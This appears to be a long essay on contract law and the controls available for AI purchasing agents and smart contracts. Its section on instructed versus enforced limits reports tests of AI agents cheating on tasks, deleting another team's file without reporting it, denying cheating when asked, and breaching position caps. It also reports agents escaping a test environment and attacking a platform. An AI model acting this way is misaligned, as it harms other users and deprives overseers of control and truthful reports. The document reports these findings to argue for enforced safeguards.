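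The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have allowed a court to set the contract aside if the mistake would have been obvious to a reasonable person who knew the circumstances. Under that test, what Boonen had foreseen while programming mattered much less, because anyone who saw the price would have suspected an error.

Under the majority's test, even the regular supplier could probably enforce the steel order, because nobody there had designed the sales system to exploit customers' mistakes. The result would change if an employee noticed the error in time and let the system confirm the order anyway. Mance's test, which is closer to Article 8, would probably release the manufacturer, although an unusual quantity is weaker evidence of a mistake than an absurd price.

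The majority's rule makes automated deals more certain. A supplier can cut steel as soon as its system confirms an order, without worrying that a judge will later find the order suspicious. But the rule also rewards a company for not looking for errors, since a company that never sees an error cannot knowingly exploit it. Mance's rule gives both sides a reason to build in checks. It seems better when the price alone makes the mistake plain, particularly if the other party has not yet spent anything relying on the deal.

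The majority's test may not suit AI agents. It was designed for deterministic programs, the kind involved in the case according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). The engineers who trained the model behind a sales agent may never have heard of the steel supplier or considered its customers' mistakes. Delegates drafting the UN model law discussed inferring a party's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which it was used, but eventually left the question to judges.

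### Settling the risk by contract

Companies can avoid some of this uncertainty by allocating the risk in their contracts. The European Law Institute (ELI), an association that drafts proposals for European legislation, is working with UNCITRAL on model terms that companies can use. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, expect legislation to take time and offer contract terms as a quicker solution. ELI has not yet approved their working draft of May 2026.

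The third term, which follows terms on settings and permitted systems, corresponds to Article 5. In it, the parties agree not to challenge an action solely because a permitted system took it without human supervision. They can give up this objection by agreement, although they cannot make a contract legally valid that way. They keep every other objection that the law or their contract allows.

The fourth term makes the party using a system bear the legal effects of its actions, then offers four ways to deal with unexpected ones:

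| Option | How the user can escape an unexpected action | What happens if the user stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A | The action does not bind the user if it meets the contract's definition of an unexpected outcome. | The user is still free of it. |
| B | The user promptly objects that it could not reasonably have expected the action, and the other party agrees to release it. | The action binds the user. |
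| C | The action must meet the contract's definition, and the user must promptly give notice that it rejects it. The user may also choose to accept it. | The draft does not specify the effect. |
| D | The action must meet the contract's definition, and the user must promptly give notice that it rejects it. | The action binds the user. |

Options A, C and D depend on how the contract defines an unexpected outcome, and the draft offers three definitions. The first covers actions outside the parameters or purposes stated in the contract. The second covers actions that the parties could not reasonably have expected, and the third covers departures from the parameters or objectives that the user set for its system.

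If the framework contract limits each order to 50 tonnes, the 200-tonne order is unexpected under the first definition, and the supplier can program its own system to reject it. If the limit appears only in the manufacturer's settings, the supplier has no way of spotting the error but could still bear the loss under the third definition.

Unlike Article 8, options A, C and D do not require the manufacturer to prove what the supplier knew or should have known. The wholesaler could enforce the order under Article 8 but might lose it under a contract with these terms. A supplier should therefore insist on limits it can see, or charge more for the added risk.

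Option C also lets the manufacturer speculate on steel prices. It can accept the 200 tonnes and sell the surplus at a profit if prices rise after the mistaken order, or reject the steel if they fall. Requiring prompt notice limits this speculation but does not prevent it. Option D fits human control best, because a manufacturer that wants to escape a bad order has to employ someone who will notice it quickly. Option B offers little protection against a supplier that wants to keep the sale.

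Consumers are in a weaker position because they rarely negotiate framework contracts with shops. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner accept that their terms would need changes before businesses could use them with consumers, partly because of the law on unfair terms. In 2025 the European Law Institute published its *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*. Like the UN model law, these rules cover the effects of using an assistant, but they also cover the contract under which the consumer obtains it, set design requirements and deal with suppliers' liability to third parties. The design requirements and liability rules give the company that built the assistant a reason to prevent errors, which it can usually do better than the consumer.

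### Tool, legal agent or legal person

The UN model law treats an automated system as a tool with no will or legal personality of its own. Its drafters at UNCITRAL kept the words "autonomous" and "decision" out of its articles so as not to suggest otherwise. Deborah DeMott, the American scholar who drafted an influential 2006 restatement of agency law, takes a similar view in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026). According to Mik's *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), she considers an AI agent an instrument that a developer creates and a user deploys, "and not the common law agent of either".

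DeMott's main reason is that agency is a relationship between two persons who have both consented to it. The agent must act loyally under the other's control and is liable for losses it causes, so it needs assets of its own. Software meets none of these requirements, however complicated it becomes.

She nonetheless thinks parts of agency law, such as apparent authority, could help people who deal with AI agents. Under this doctrine, a company that leads outsiders to believe someone may act for it has to honour the resulting deals, even if it secretly limited that person's authority. By analogy, the manufacturer could not get out of its deal with the wholesaler by revealing that it had privately told its agent to buy no more than 50 tonnes.

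Mik considers this unnecessary, because if the agent is a tool, its user is responsible anyway. She also doubts that the doctrine fits, because it requires the outsider to perceive both a company and somebody acting for it, and customers of an online shop may see only the shop.

*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) supports her point. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The case concerned misleading information, not the formation of a contract, but it shows how an adjudicator may respond to a company that blames its software.

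Agency law also treats a principal as knowing the important facts that its agent knows. If this rule applied to software, the regular supplier would be treated as knowing that 200 tonnes was abnormal, because its system held three years of orders. DeMott notes that the rule could simplify litigation, but might also treat a company as knowing everything its AI had processed or could have inferred. Mik objects that the rule was made for human memory, and that it is difficult to extract what a neural network "knows". The objective part of Article 8 can produce the same result without treating the software as an agent, because it depends on what the supplier should have known.

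**Vague instructions are a harder problem for the view that an AI agent is a tool.** If a manufacturer tells its agent to keep the factory supplied at the lowest cost, the agent may agree to a three-year minimum purchase that the manufacturer did not choose. UNCITRAL acknowledges renewed debate over whether the output of non-deterministic systems expresses the will of their users. In *Algorithmic Contracts* (2017), Lauren Scholz proposed treating some contracting algorithms as "constructive agents" of the companies that use them.

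DeMott's side can reply that courts judge intention by outward signs, and the supplier saw an ordinary acceptance. The manufacturer intended to let its agent settle the terms, much as someone who signs a form with blanks lets another person fill them in. If vague instructions released the user from the contract, companies would have a reason to make them vaguer. The objection still holds when the supplier can tell that the manufacturer would never have wanted the term, the situation Article 8 addresses.

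Another proposal is to make the system a legal person. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would then be responsible for the damage they caused. Supporters of legal personality can answer DeMott that companies have no minds either, and legislatures still let them own property and make contracts. A law could require each AI agent to have a fund or insurance to pay its debts.

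If an agent with a €50,000 fund ordered €160,000 worth of steel and the manufacturer using it owed nothing more, the supplier could lose €110,000, and the manufacturer might have less reason to supervise the agent. Supporters of this limit on liability might reply that the manufacturer can already limit its losses by buying through a subsidiary with little money. But a subsidiary has human directors with legal duties, and a cautious supplier can ask the parent company for a guarantee. A legislature that mainly wants suppliers to be paid could require companies to insure their AI agents and keep the companies liable for whatever the insurance does not cover.

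## Limits set in advance and approval at the moment of action

A company usually has to honour the orders its purchasing agent places, so it has good reason to set limits on the agent in advance and to have a person approve the riskiest orders. A limit set once applies to thousands of orders, but it stops only the kinds of mistake that the person who set it thought of. Having a buyer read an order takes more time, but the buyer may notice a problem nobody foresaw.

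### Common limits and their gaps

A mandate is a recorded statement of what an automated system may do for its user, with its limits. A mandate for buying steel plate might contain these five:

| Limit | Example | A mistake it would not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on each order | No order above €20,000 | Three orders of €19,000 on the same day |
| Total budget | No more than €60,000 a month | Spending the budget on a grade that the factory cannot weld |
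| Permitted suppliers | Only six mills that the company has inspected | A bad price from one of the six |
| Price band | Between €750 and €850 a tonne | Plate that the factory does not need |
| Expiry date | No orders after 31 March | Any mistake before that date |

The price band has a lower end because a suspiciously cheap offer may be a fraud or the wrong product.

A person who sets separate limits can overlook their combined effect. If each of the six mills has its own cap of €20,000 a month, the agent can spend €120,000 a month. Adding a seventh mill raises that to €140,000, although nobody approved a higher total. The payment provider Dakota guards against this in its rules for agents' mandates, which require a user who adds a payee to also have a ceiling on the total amount or number of payments.

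Tight limits also block good purchases. If the market price of plate rises to €870 a tonne, an agent with the price band above cannot buy any, and the factory may run out. Somebody therefore has to revise the limits as conditions change, and an expiry date makes sure they do.

### Instructions and enforced limits

A company can state a limit in the agent's instructions, for example by telling it never to spend more than €20,000 on an order. An instructed limit like this works only if the agent follows it. The company can also have its bank or purchasing software refuse any order above €20,000. The agent cannot exceed this enforced limit on its own, because separate software checks the order.

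Tests of current models show why an instruction may not be enough. In December 2026, the safety-testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

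Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeated every scenario variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage that several software teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A purchasing agent might similarly stay within its budget by cancelling another department's order.

The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. The figures also do not predict how many of the manufacturer's 4,000 monthly orders would go wrong, since cheating on Gray Swan's tasks is not the same as overspending on steel. But even the best model sometimes cheated, and the worst cheated more than 70 times as often. A manufacturer that relies on instructions alone therefore faces a risk that could change greatly whenever its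 software vendor switches models.

Firmer wording helps, but it is not fully reliable. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) found that warnings not to cheat on cybersecurity tasks cut the average cheating rate across 22 models from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four of the models cheated more.

An agent may also respect a limit in one situation and break it in another. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested eight models, most of them now outdated, in simulated markets that capped the size of a trader's position. GPT-5.4-mini broke the limit in 92% of the cases in which it acted under one of three test settings, but never under the other two. A company that had tested it only under those two would have concluded that it always respected the limit.

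Asking the agent afterwards is also a poor check. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit to cheating when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

Enforced limits also protect against agents that are merely stuck. *Token Budgets* (2026) documents 63 cases between 2023 and 2026 in which AI agents in real use overran their budgets. The money went on running the agents, which can, for instance, keep retrying a failing step. The paper proposes a cap that holds even if the agent never stops. Its cases are all overruns, so they do not show how common overruns are.

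A limit is only as strong as the barrier between the agent and the software that enforces it. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A spending cap in a settings file on the agent's own computer is therefore weaker than one at the manufacturer's bank.

Software can also enforce only the limits it can check. It can compare a price with €850, but it cannot easily tell whether a three-year contract is wise or whether a supplier's excuse for a late delivery is honest. Rules on such matters have to remain instructions, or the decisions have to go to a person.

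It still makes sense to tell the agent about an enforced limit, because an agent that does not know its cap may spend an hour negotiating a deal that the bank then refuses. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) notes that systems which enforce a limit often also disclose it, which makes it unclear whether enforcement or disclosure changed the agent's behaviour. Its experiment on coding agents varies the two separately to test the hypothesis that an agent that knows its budget should waste less of it.

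### A mandate the seller can check

A cap at the manufacturer's bank may stop a payment, but the supplier cannot tell from the stopped payment that the order exceeded the agent's limits, and may already have cut the steel. To avoid this, the manufacturer can send the supplier a signed mandate along with the order.

Google announced a standard for doing this, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. It has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes open standards and will develop AP2 further. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the AI agent as a potential attacker, so it requires everyone who checks a mandate to use deterministic code, not a language model.

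AP2 uses two mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how it may pay and goes to the companies that handle the money. Each begins as an "open" mandate, which sets conditions, and ends as a "closed" one, which authorises a particular purchase.

In the specification's own example, a user wants a pair of gold trainers from one shop for no more than $200, and leaves the agent to buy them. The purchase goes through these steps:

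1. The agent drafts the open mandates. They name the shoe, the quantity, the shop and the maximum price, and they expire after an hour.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, shows the user the drafts. She confirms her identity, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates. They include the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them.
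3. The agent finds the shoes, and the shop signs a checkout that states the item, the price of $199 and the terms for returns.
4. The agent signs the closed mandates. Both contain a hash of the checkout, a short code calculated from its contents. Changing the shoe or the price would change the hash.
5. The credential provider, the company that supplies the user's payment details, checks the payment against her conditions. If it meets them, the provider issues a token that the shop can use to collect the money.
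6. The shop checks that the hash matches the checkout it signed and that the purchase meets every condition in the checkout mandate. If any check fails, it must refuse and return an error.
7. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this purchase and takes the payment. The shop and the processor then return signed receipts.

If the user is present, she approves the finished checkout herself. If she is absent, a merchant that is unsure whether it can meet her needs may require her to return and confirm the purchase, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. A steel supplier could do this if it received an order for a grade that the manufacturer had never bought before.

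The mandates and receipts record what the user allowed, what the agent bought, what the merchant agreed to and whether the payment succeeded. If the agent had bought $250 shoes, they would show that the credential provider should have refused the payment, because the price limit is in the payment mandate. AP2 leaves others to decide who bears the loss.

The record can also be complete and still reflect a misunderstanding. Since the agent drafts the mandates, it might put down a men's size 9 when the user asked for a women's. The trusted surface guarantees that she sees the draft, but she might not read it. If she signs without noticing the mistake, the purchase passes every later check.

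Another gap is that an agent could in principle show the same open mandate to several shops and buy the shoes several times. The specification forbids this but makes the agent responsible for complying. A credential provider could enforce the same rule independently of the agent by counting purchases. AP2's *Payment Mandate* requires such counting for repeat purchases, where each new payment has to fit within what remains of a total budget.

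The manufacturer could use most of these conditions for steel, including a list of suppliers, a range for each payment, a monthly budget and a range of payment dates. The specification has no standard condition for price per tonne, delivery date or test certificates, but users can define new conditions if they specify how to check them. Until suppliers can process these new conditions, the manufacturer could approximate a price limit by fixing the quantity at 20 tonnes and the maximum payment at €17,000, or €850 a tonne.

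### Limits in the contract

A supplier can use a mandate to check a single order, and a framework contract can also include promises about the system that places all the orders. The draft terms for businesses by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner begin with two such promises.

Under term 1, each party must make its system's settings match the parameters and objectives in the contract, and guarantees that it has done so. If the contract limits orders to 50 tonnes and the manufacturer sets its agent's maximum at 500, the manufacturer breaches the contract before the agent orders anything. The term makes sense only if the contract states parameters and the system lets its user set them. If the agent's only setting is a written instruction, the manufacturer could formally comply by including the 50-tonne limit, yet the agent could still order 200 tonnes. A careful supplier would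 therefore ask for an enforced limit.

Term 2 requires each party to use an eligible system. The contract can list particular systems, set technical specifications or functional requirements, or accept any suitable system. The draft offers three consequences for using an ineligible one:

- Option A takes the system's actions outside the contract's terms, so the general law applies to them.
- Option B treats its use as a breach of contract.
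- Option C makes the user bear the legal effects of the system's actions and compensate the other party for any losses. The parties can add that the user may not escape an action by calling it unexpected.

Option C protects the supplier best, because the supplier can hold the manufacturer to the order and recover its losses. Option A could leave the supplier worse off than it would be with no term at all, since it might lose the benefit of other terms it had negotiated, such as a deadline for objecting to an order.

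A list of named systems may also go out of date quickly. If the contract names a version of the agent and the vendor updates it, the manufacturer could breach term 2 without knowing. The parties can avoid this problem by setting functional requirements instead, for instance that any system must reject orders above 50 tonnes and keep a log, whatever model it runs on.

The European Law Institute's rules on digital assistants require an assistant to be designed so that a consumer can set its parameters and can confirm or prevent a contract before the assistant concludes it. She could use both kinds of control, for example by letting the assistant reorder washing powder by itself below €15 and having it ask her about anything else.

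### Approval before the deal

Web sales law already requires a moment of approval. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, an online shop must label its final button "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. Otherwise the order does not bind the consumer. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered a hotel booking made through a button labelled "complete booking" in German. It held that only the words on the button count, not the rest of the page. It left a German court to decide whether those words made the duty to pay clear enough.

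The EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 requires web shops to give customers a way to find and fix input errors before they order, which is why most shops show a summary page first. Businesses dealing with each other may agree to waive this requirement.

Both rules assume that a person is looking at the screen. If an AI agent presses the button, no person sees the warning on its label. AP2 moves approval earlier. Before the agent shops without the user, it must repeat back what it believes she wants, and she must approve this. This lets her correct a misunderstanding, but she approves conditions without seeing the final item and price.

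Many companies require two people for a large payment, one to enter it and another to release it. A dishonest employee then needs an accomplice, and the second person may catch the first one's mistake. If a company replaces the person who enters payments with an AI agent, only one person is left, even though the procedure still has two steps. Two-person approval is probably most useful for changes to the mandate, because a mistaken increase in a cap affects every later order.

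Escalation means sending only some cases to a person. *Think Before You Act* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to place a $45,000 order with a verified supplier when the threshold for approval is $10,000. The system suspends the order, sends the supply chain manager a structured message and records the request. The agent places the order only after she approves. In another example, the agent is about to contact a supplier that is not on the company's register, so it switches to a verified one without involving the manager.

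In both examples, the agent itself checks whether its plan complies with the rules, so an agent that misreads $45,000 as $4,500 would not ask for approval. The approval step is only an instructed limit unless separate software also blocks large orders.

Escalation should depend on how unfamiliar an order is as well as on its value. The agent is more likely to be wrong about a new supplier, an unfamiliar grade of steel or an unusual delivery term because it has less experience to draw on. The company might therefore require the manager to approve a €2,000 order from a mill it has never used, but let the agent place a €16,000 order identical to the last fifty.

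### When a review pays for itself

A company can estimate which orders are worth reviewing. Let *p* be the chance that an order contains a serious error, *c* the chance that a reviewer catches the error, *L* the loss if it goes through, and *r* the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, it falls to *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L*, because the reviewer misses some errors. The review therefore saves *p* × *c* × *L* on average, and it pays when

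*p* × *c* × *L* > *r*, or equivalently *L* > *r* / (*p* × *c*).

Suppose one order in 200 contains a serious error (*p* = 0.5%) and the reviewer catches 60% of errors (*c* = 60%). A review costs €15 for 20 minutes of a buyer's time at €45 an hour. Then *p* × *c* is 0.003, and review saves money on average when the potential loss exceeds €5,000 (€15 ÷ 0.003). If the reviewer catches only 20% of errors, the threshold rises to €15,000.

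The second result may count against requiring more approvals after an expensive mistake, which is often a manager's instinct. If more requests make the buyer less attentive, *c* falls and fewer of the reviews are worth doing. It would be better to send her fewer orders and give her more time for each.

The loss is usually smaller than the value of the order. If the agent orders 200 tonnes of plate and the factory needs 20, the manufacturer can resell the other 180. At a loss of €200 a tonne, *L* is €36,000, and a €15 review saves €108 on average. For a routine €16,000 order on which the likely mistake would cost €1,600, the review saves only €4.80.

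The formula also supports escalating unfamiliar transactions to a person. If a first order from a new supplier has a one-in-twenty chance of containing a serious error, *p* is 5% and the threshold falls from €5,000 to €500.

A second reviewer is harder to justify. If she also catches 60% of errors, independently of the first, the two together catch 84%. But her review helps only when the first reviewer has missed an error, so at €15 it is worth paying for only when the potential loss exceeds €12,500. If she trusts the first reviewer and only glances at the order, her review may never be worth its cost.

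The formula's inputs are uncertain. A company can estimate *p* from past orders and *c* by planting faulty ones, but both may change with a new model or a busy month. The cost *r* should also include delays and good orders that the reviewer rejects.

Correlated errors cause a more serious problem, because the formula treats every order separately. If a faulty price feed makes the agent overpay by €100 on each of 300 orders, none of them comes near the threshold, but the company loses €30,000. A buyer could check ten of the 300 at random for €150. If she has a 60% chance of noticing each overpayment and her misses are independent, she would miss all ten only about once in 10,000 times. But if her screen takes its reference price from the same faulty feed, she will probably miss all ten.

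Small orders can also add up to a large purchase without any shared error behind them. An agent that needs $45,000 worth of steel could place five orders of $9,000 and never reach a $10,000 approval threshold, whether or not it is trying to avoid the manager. The company can prevent this by applying the threshold to each supplier's total over a week and enforcing a budget across all suppliers.

Finally, the company will normally count only its own losses in *L*. Suppose wrongly refusing a good borrower costs a bank €800 in profit. At the same error and catch rates as before, a €15 review would save the bank only €2.40 on average. If the refusal also costs the borrower €10,000, the review would save the two of them €32.40 on average, more than it costs, but the bank would still skip it unless a law or a regulator required it.

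## Stopping, reversing and correcting automated performance

Limits and approvals don't prevent every mistake, so a company also needs a way to deal with the rest. It may be able to stop the system from doing more, undo what the system has done, or leave the result in place and settle the loss with money.

Suppose the manufacturer's agent has bought 20 tonnes of plate for €16,000, and a program pays the supplier when the factory's weighbridge reports the delivery. The lorry brings the wrong grade. If a buyer notices while the lorry is still at the gate, she can stop the payment. If the program has already paid, the supplier can take back the plate and return the €16,000, which undoes the deal. Or the manufacturer can keep the plate for a less demanding job, and the supplier can take €3,000 off the next invoice as compensation.

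Stopping automated performance is usually easier than reversing or correcting it, but it affects only the future. Switching off the purchasing agent prevents new orders, though the manufacturer is still bound by orders that suppliers have already accepted. Stopping can also be a mistake. If the manufacturer stopped a payment because the buyer misread the certificate, and the plate was the right grade, the payment is now late.

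An automated transaction becomes harder to reverse as people act on its result. For example, a supplier cannot take back metal plate that a factory has already cut and welded. Compensation is still possible at that point if the other side can pay. If the supplier goes bankrupt, a manufacturer with a claim for damages normally has to share what is left with other creditors, but one that can still identify its own property may recover all of it.

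### Why smart contracts are hard to stop or undo

If the payment program runs on the manufacturer's own server, an engineer can shut it down. No one can shut down a smart contract on a public blockchain this way, because thousands of computers run the code and the others keep running it if one stops. Once the programmers have published the code, the parties can generally change what it does only through functions the programmers included.

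Past payments are even harder to change. Each block of the record includes a hash of the previous block, so altering an old payment would invalidate every later block. The practical way to reverse a payment is to make a new one in the opposite direction, which requires the recipient's cooperation or cryptographic key.

This rigidity is partly intentional. A supplier that has never dealt with the manufacturer can read the code, see that nobody can hold back the money, and start cutting steel. Any power to intervene weakens that assurance. Companies that know each other can instead use a private blockchain, where a few members run all the computers and can agree to correct the record. Each member then has to trust that the others won't agree to a change that harms it.

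### The DAO

In 2016, users of the Ethereum blockchain reversed a theft, although nobody had planned a way to do it. The victim was an investment fund called The DAO, short for "decentralised autonomous organisation". That spring, investors had paid in about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth roughly $150 million. In return they got tokens that let them vote on which projects to fund. The fund's published terms gave its code precedence over any description of it in words.

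An investor in The DAO who disliked the fund's decisions could split off and take her share. The code for this sent her the money before it reduced her recorded balance. On 17 June an attacker used a program that requested another payment each time it received one. Because the balance had not yet changed, the code paid again each time. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth $50–60 million. Programmers had publicly described this type of flaw days earlier, but changing The DAO's code required a two-week vote of its investors.

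The stolen ether could still be recovered because an unrelated rule made anyone who split off from The DAO wait about four weeks before withdrawing. Ethereum's developers used the time to write new software for the whole network, which moved The DAO's ether, including the stolen part, to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. In an informal vote weighted by ether holdings, about 87% of the vote supported the change, although voters held only around 5% of all ether.

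Most of the network switched to the new software on 20 July, but a minority kept running the old version, which split the blockchain in two. Investors got their money back on the main blockchain, still called Ethereum, but the theft was not reversed on the other, Ethereum Classic.

Opponents argued that the attacker had only used the code that every investor had accepted, and that no payment is final if a majority can rewrite the record. The first argument is weak because nobody had meant to let one investor withdraw other people's money, and the Law Commission of England and Wales later rejected the idea that parties agree to whatever their program does. The second is stronger because a vote with very low turnout decided a question of ownership that would normally go to a judge.

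Other victims cannot expect the same help. In 2017 a user of wallet software from the company Parity accidentally took control of code shared by hundreds of wallets, then triggered its self-destruct function. This locked up more than 500,000 ether, worth about $150 million. Voters holding most of the ether in another informal vote opposed a rescue, and the money stayed locked. A manufacturer that has paid €16,000 for the wrong steel has no chance of persuading a whole network to change its software.

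### Building in a way to intervene

Before publishing the code, the parties therefore have to provide for intervention. Each way of doing so gives someone a power that the other side has to trust them not to misuse.

The simplest control is a pause function. Before each payment, the code checks a stored setting, which the holder of a particular key can change to "paused". The buyer at the factory gate could use it to hold the €16,000 while she checks the plate. She could also use it to withhold a payment that is due until the supplier offers a discount. A pause that expires after a few days limits this pressure.

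Upgradeable code goes further by letting an administrator replace the contract's rules, for example to repair a flaw like The DAO's. The programmers divide the contract into a fixed part, which holds the money, and a replaceable part, which contains the rules. The administrator can then direct the fixed part to new rules. Upgradeable code requires the most trust, because the new rules could send all the money to the administrator. A supplier that checked the code last week also has to check it again before relying on it.

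A time delay reduces that danger. If new rules take effect only after ten days, the supplier can read them and withdraw first. But the delay also applies to urgent repairs, and a thief who reads the announcement learns where the flaw is. Combining an immediate pause with a delayed upgrade makes sense, because somebody can freeze the money while everyone examines the repair. A delay on payments also gives people time to notice mistakes, though the supplier waits longer for its money.

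The contract can also require several people to approve an intervention. Suppose there are three keys, and in a given year each has a 5% chance of theft and a 5% chance of loss, independently of the others. The number of keys needed makes a large difference:

| Keys needed | Chance that thieves can use the power | Chance that lost keys make it unusable |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 14.3% | 0.01% |
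| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Three of three | 0.01% | 14.3% |

Requiring two of three keys is a reasonable compromise, but only if the keys are independent. In 2022 thieves stole more than $600 million from the Ronin network, which served an online game. Withdrawals needed five of nine keys, but the game's developer held four and had temporary permission to use a fifth. In 2025 thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Several people had to approve the transfer, but the thieves had tampered with the software that displayed it, so the approvers saw a harmless transaction.

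In escrow, a neutral third party holds the money until both sides have performed. Requiring two of three keys to release the money can serve the same purpose without giving the third party full control. The manufacturer and the supplier each hold one key and release the money together if all goes well. If they disagree, the third key-holder sides with one of them. She cannot take the money alone, but she could conspire with either company, and the manufacturer's €16,000 is tied up until it is released.

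The third key-holder can also be a named arbitrator, who hears both sides before she decides. The code can restrict her to paying the supplier, refunding the manufacturer or dividing the sum, so she cannot send the money to herself. The companies still have to trust her to judge well and to be available, and her fee could be a large share of the money in a €16,000 dispute.

Both arrangements work only while the contract still holds the money. A supplier that has already been paid has no reason to cooperate, so the contract should release payment after someone has inspected the steel rather than when the weighbridge registers a lorry.

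### Article 36 of the EU Data Act

Article 36 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, makes some safeguards compulsory for smart contracts that carry out agreements to share data. It could apply to a program that passes readings from the factory's cutting machines to a maintenance company for a monthly fee, but it would not apply to the steel payment.

The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that the duties fall on vendors of applications that use smart contracts and on anyone whose business involves deploying them for others under such an agreement. They must meet five requirements:

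- The smart contract must be robust enough to avoid functional errors and withstand manipulation by outsiders, and must have ways to control access.
- Safe termination and interruption must be possible. There must be a mechanism to end continued execution, and the contract must contain functions that can reset, stop or interrupt it, in particular to prevent accidental executions in future.
- If someone has to terminate or deactivate the contract, it must be possible to archive its transaction data, logic and code, so that an auditor can see what it did.
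- Rigorous access controls must protect both the contract itself and the way people govern it.
- The contract must be consistent with the data-sharing agreement that it carries out.

The vendor, or the deployer if there is no vendor, has to assess whether the smart contract meets these requirements and issue a declaration that it does.

The power to stop is especially important for data. A supplier can return money, but a maintenance company that has received the factory's trade secrets can keep copies, and nobody can verify that it has deleted them all. Article 36 does not require a way to reverse transactions. Most of the potential for abuse lies in who may stop the contract and on what grounds, which Article 36 also leaves open.

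Blockchain companies called the termination requirement a "kill switch" while the EU was negotiating the act in 2023. They objected that many smart contracts deliberately have no administrator who could use it, and that adding one would give thieves a target and governments a way to apply pressure. Parity's accident supports part of this objection, since the wrong person triggered a kill switch that destroyed the shared code.

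In November 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting the article as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would also change data protection law, including its rule on automated decisions. According to Bird & Bird's *EU Digital Omnibus package*, the Commission would not replace the article. The Commission said that the EU had no harmonised standards for smart contracts and no clear definitions of terms such as "robustness" and "access control". It also said that the termination mechanism might be incompatible with public blockchains built on unchangeable records, and that companies did not know how to carry out the required assessment, which could make it disproportionately expensive.

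The complaint about vague terms is fair, because a vendor cannot confidently declare that its code is robust if nobody has defined how robust it has to be. The complaint about unchangeable records is less convincing, because a pause function leaves the record unchanged and only affects what the code does next. A pause function is incompatible with contracts designed to have nobody in charge, but two companies exchanging machine data under a signed agreement rarely need such a contract.

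The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) presents the package as technical amendments that leave the laws' objectives unchanged. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, disputes this in the European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026), dated 5 June. He wants to keep Article 36 so that smart contracts for data sharing remain secure, interoperable and controllable, and warns that deleting it could leave a regulatory gap. He accepts that the EU should deal with the legal uncertainty, but his amendments would only cancel the proposed deletion, leaving vendors with the same undefined terms. Standards that specify who may stop a contract, and how, would address more of the objections than deleting the article or keeping it as it is.

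Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, must both agree before the article can be deleted. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text of 29 May, kept the deletion and the Commission's reasons for it. The Council took the package off its agenda in June after Germany and seven other states asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026) by AAVIT, a Czech technology association. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. White's summary, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers personal data, cookies and the reporting of cyber incidents but mentions no change on smart contracts. This suggests but does not prove that the deletion survived.

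White adds that the final negotiations can begin only when Parliament has a position. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) cites a letter in which European industry confederations did not expect Parliament to have one before early 2027. In December 2026 Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' federation, reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its talks because of divisions within its largest group, the European People's Party. Article 36 therefore remains in force. In May 2026 Germany appointed a regulator to enforce the Data Act, so a vendor there would be unwise to remove its stop function in the hope that Article 36 will be repealed.

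### What courts and arbitrators can do afterwards

A judge can give orders to the people who use a blockchain, even though she cannot rewrite the blockchain itself. In its 2021 advice to the British government, the Law Commission concluded that ordinary contract remedies also work for smart contracts, with some practical adjustments.

In rectification, a court corrects a contract that fails to record what the parties agreed. Since no one can alter the original code, Sarah Green, the law commissioner for commercial and common law, expects rectification to take the form of new code that changes the effects of the old. Rescission sets a contract aside, for instance because one party misled the other, and returns both to where they started. To do this, a court can order whoever received a payment to pay back an equal amount. It can also award damages and leave the transaction as it is.

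Green predicts that automation will change which remedies people ask for. A program pays automatically, so fewer claimants will need a court to force the other side to perform. More will complain that the program performed badly and ask for a correction. She also expects programmers to be involved in more disputes, because they can make mistakes. The Law Commission advised parties to agree beforehand who bears the risk of coding errors, false data and changes to the underlying system.

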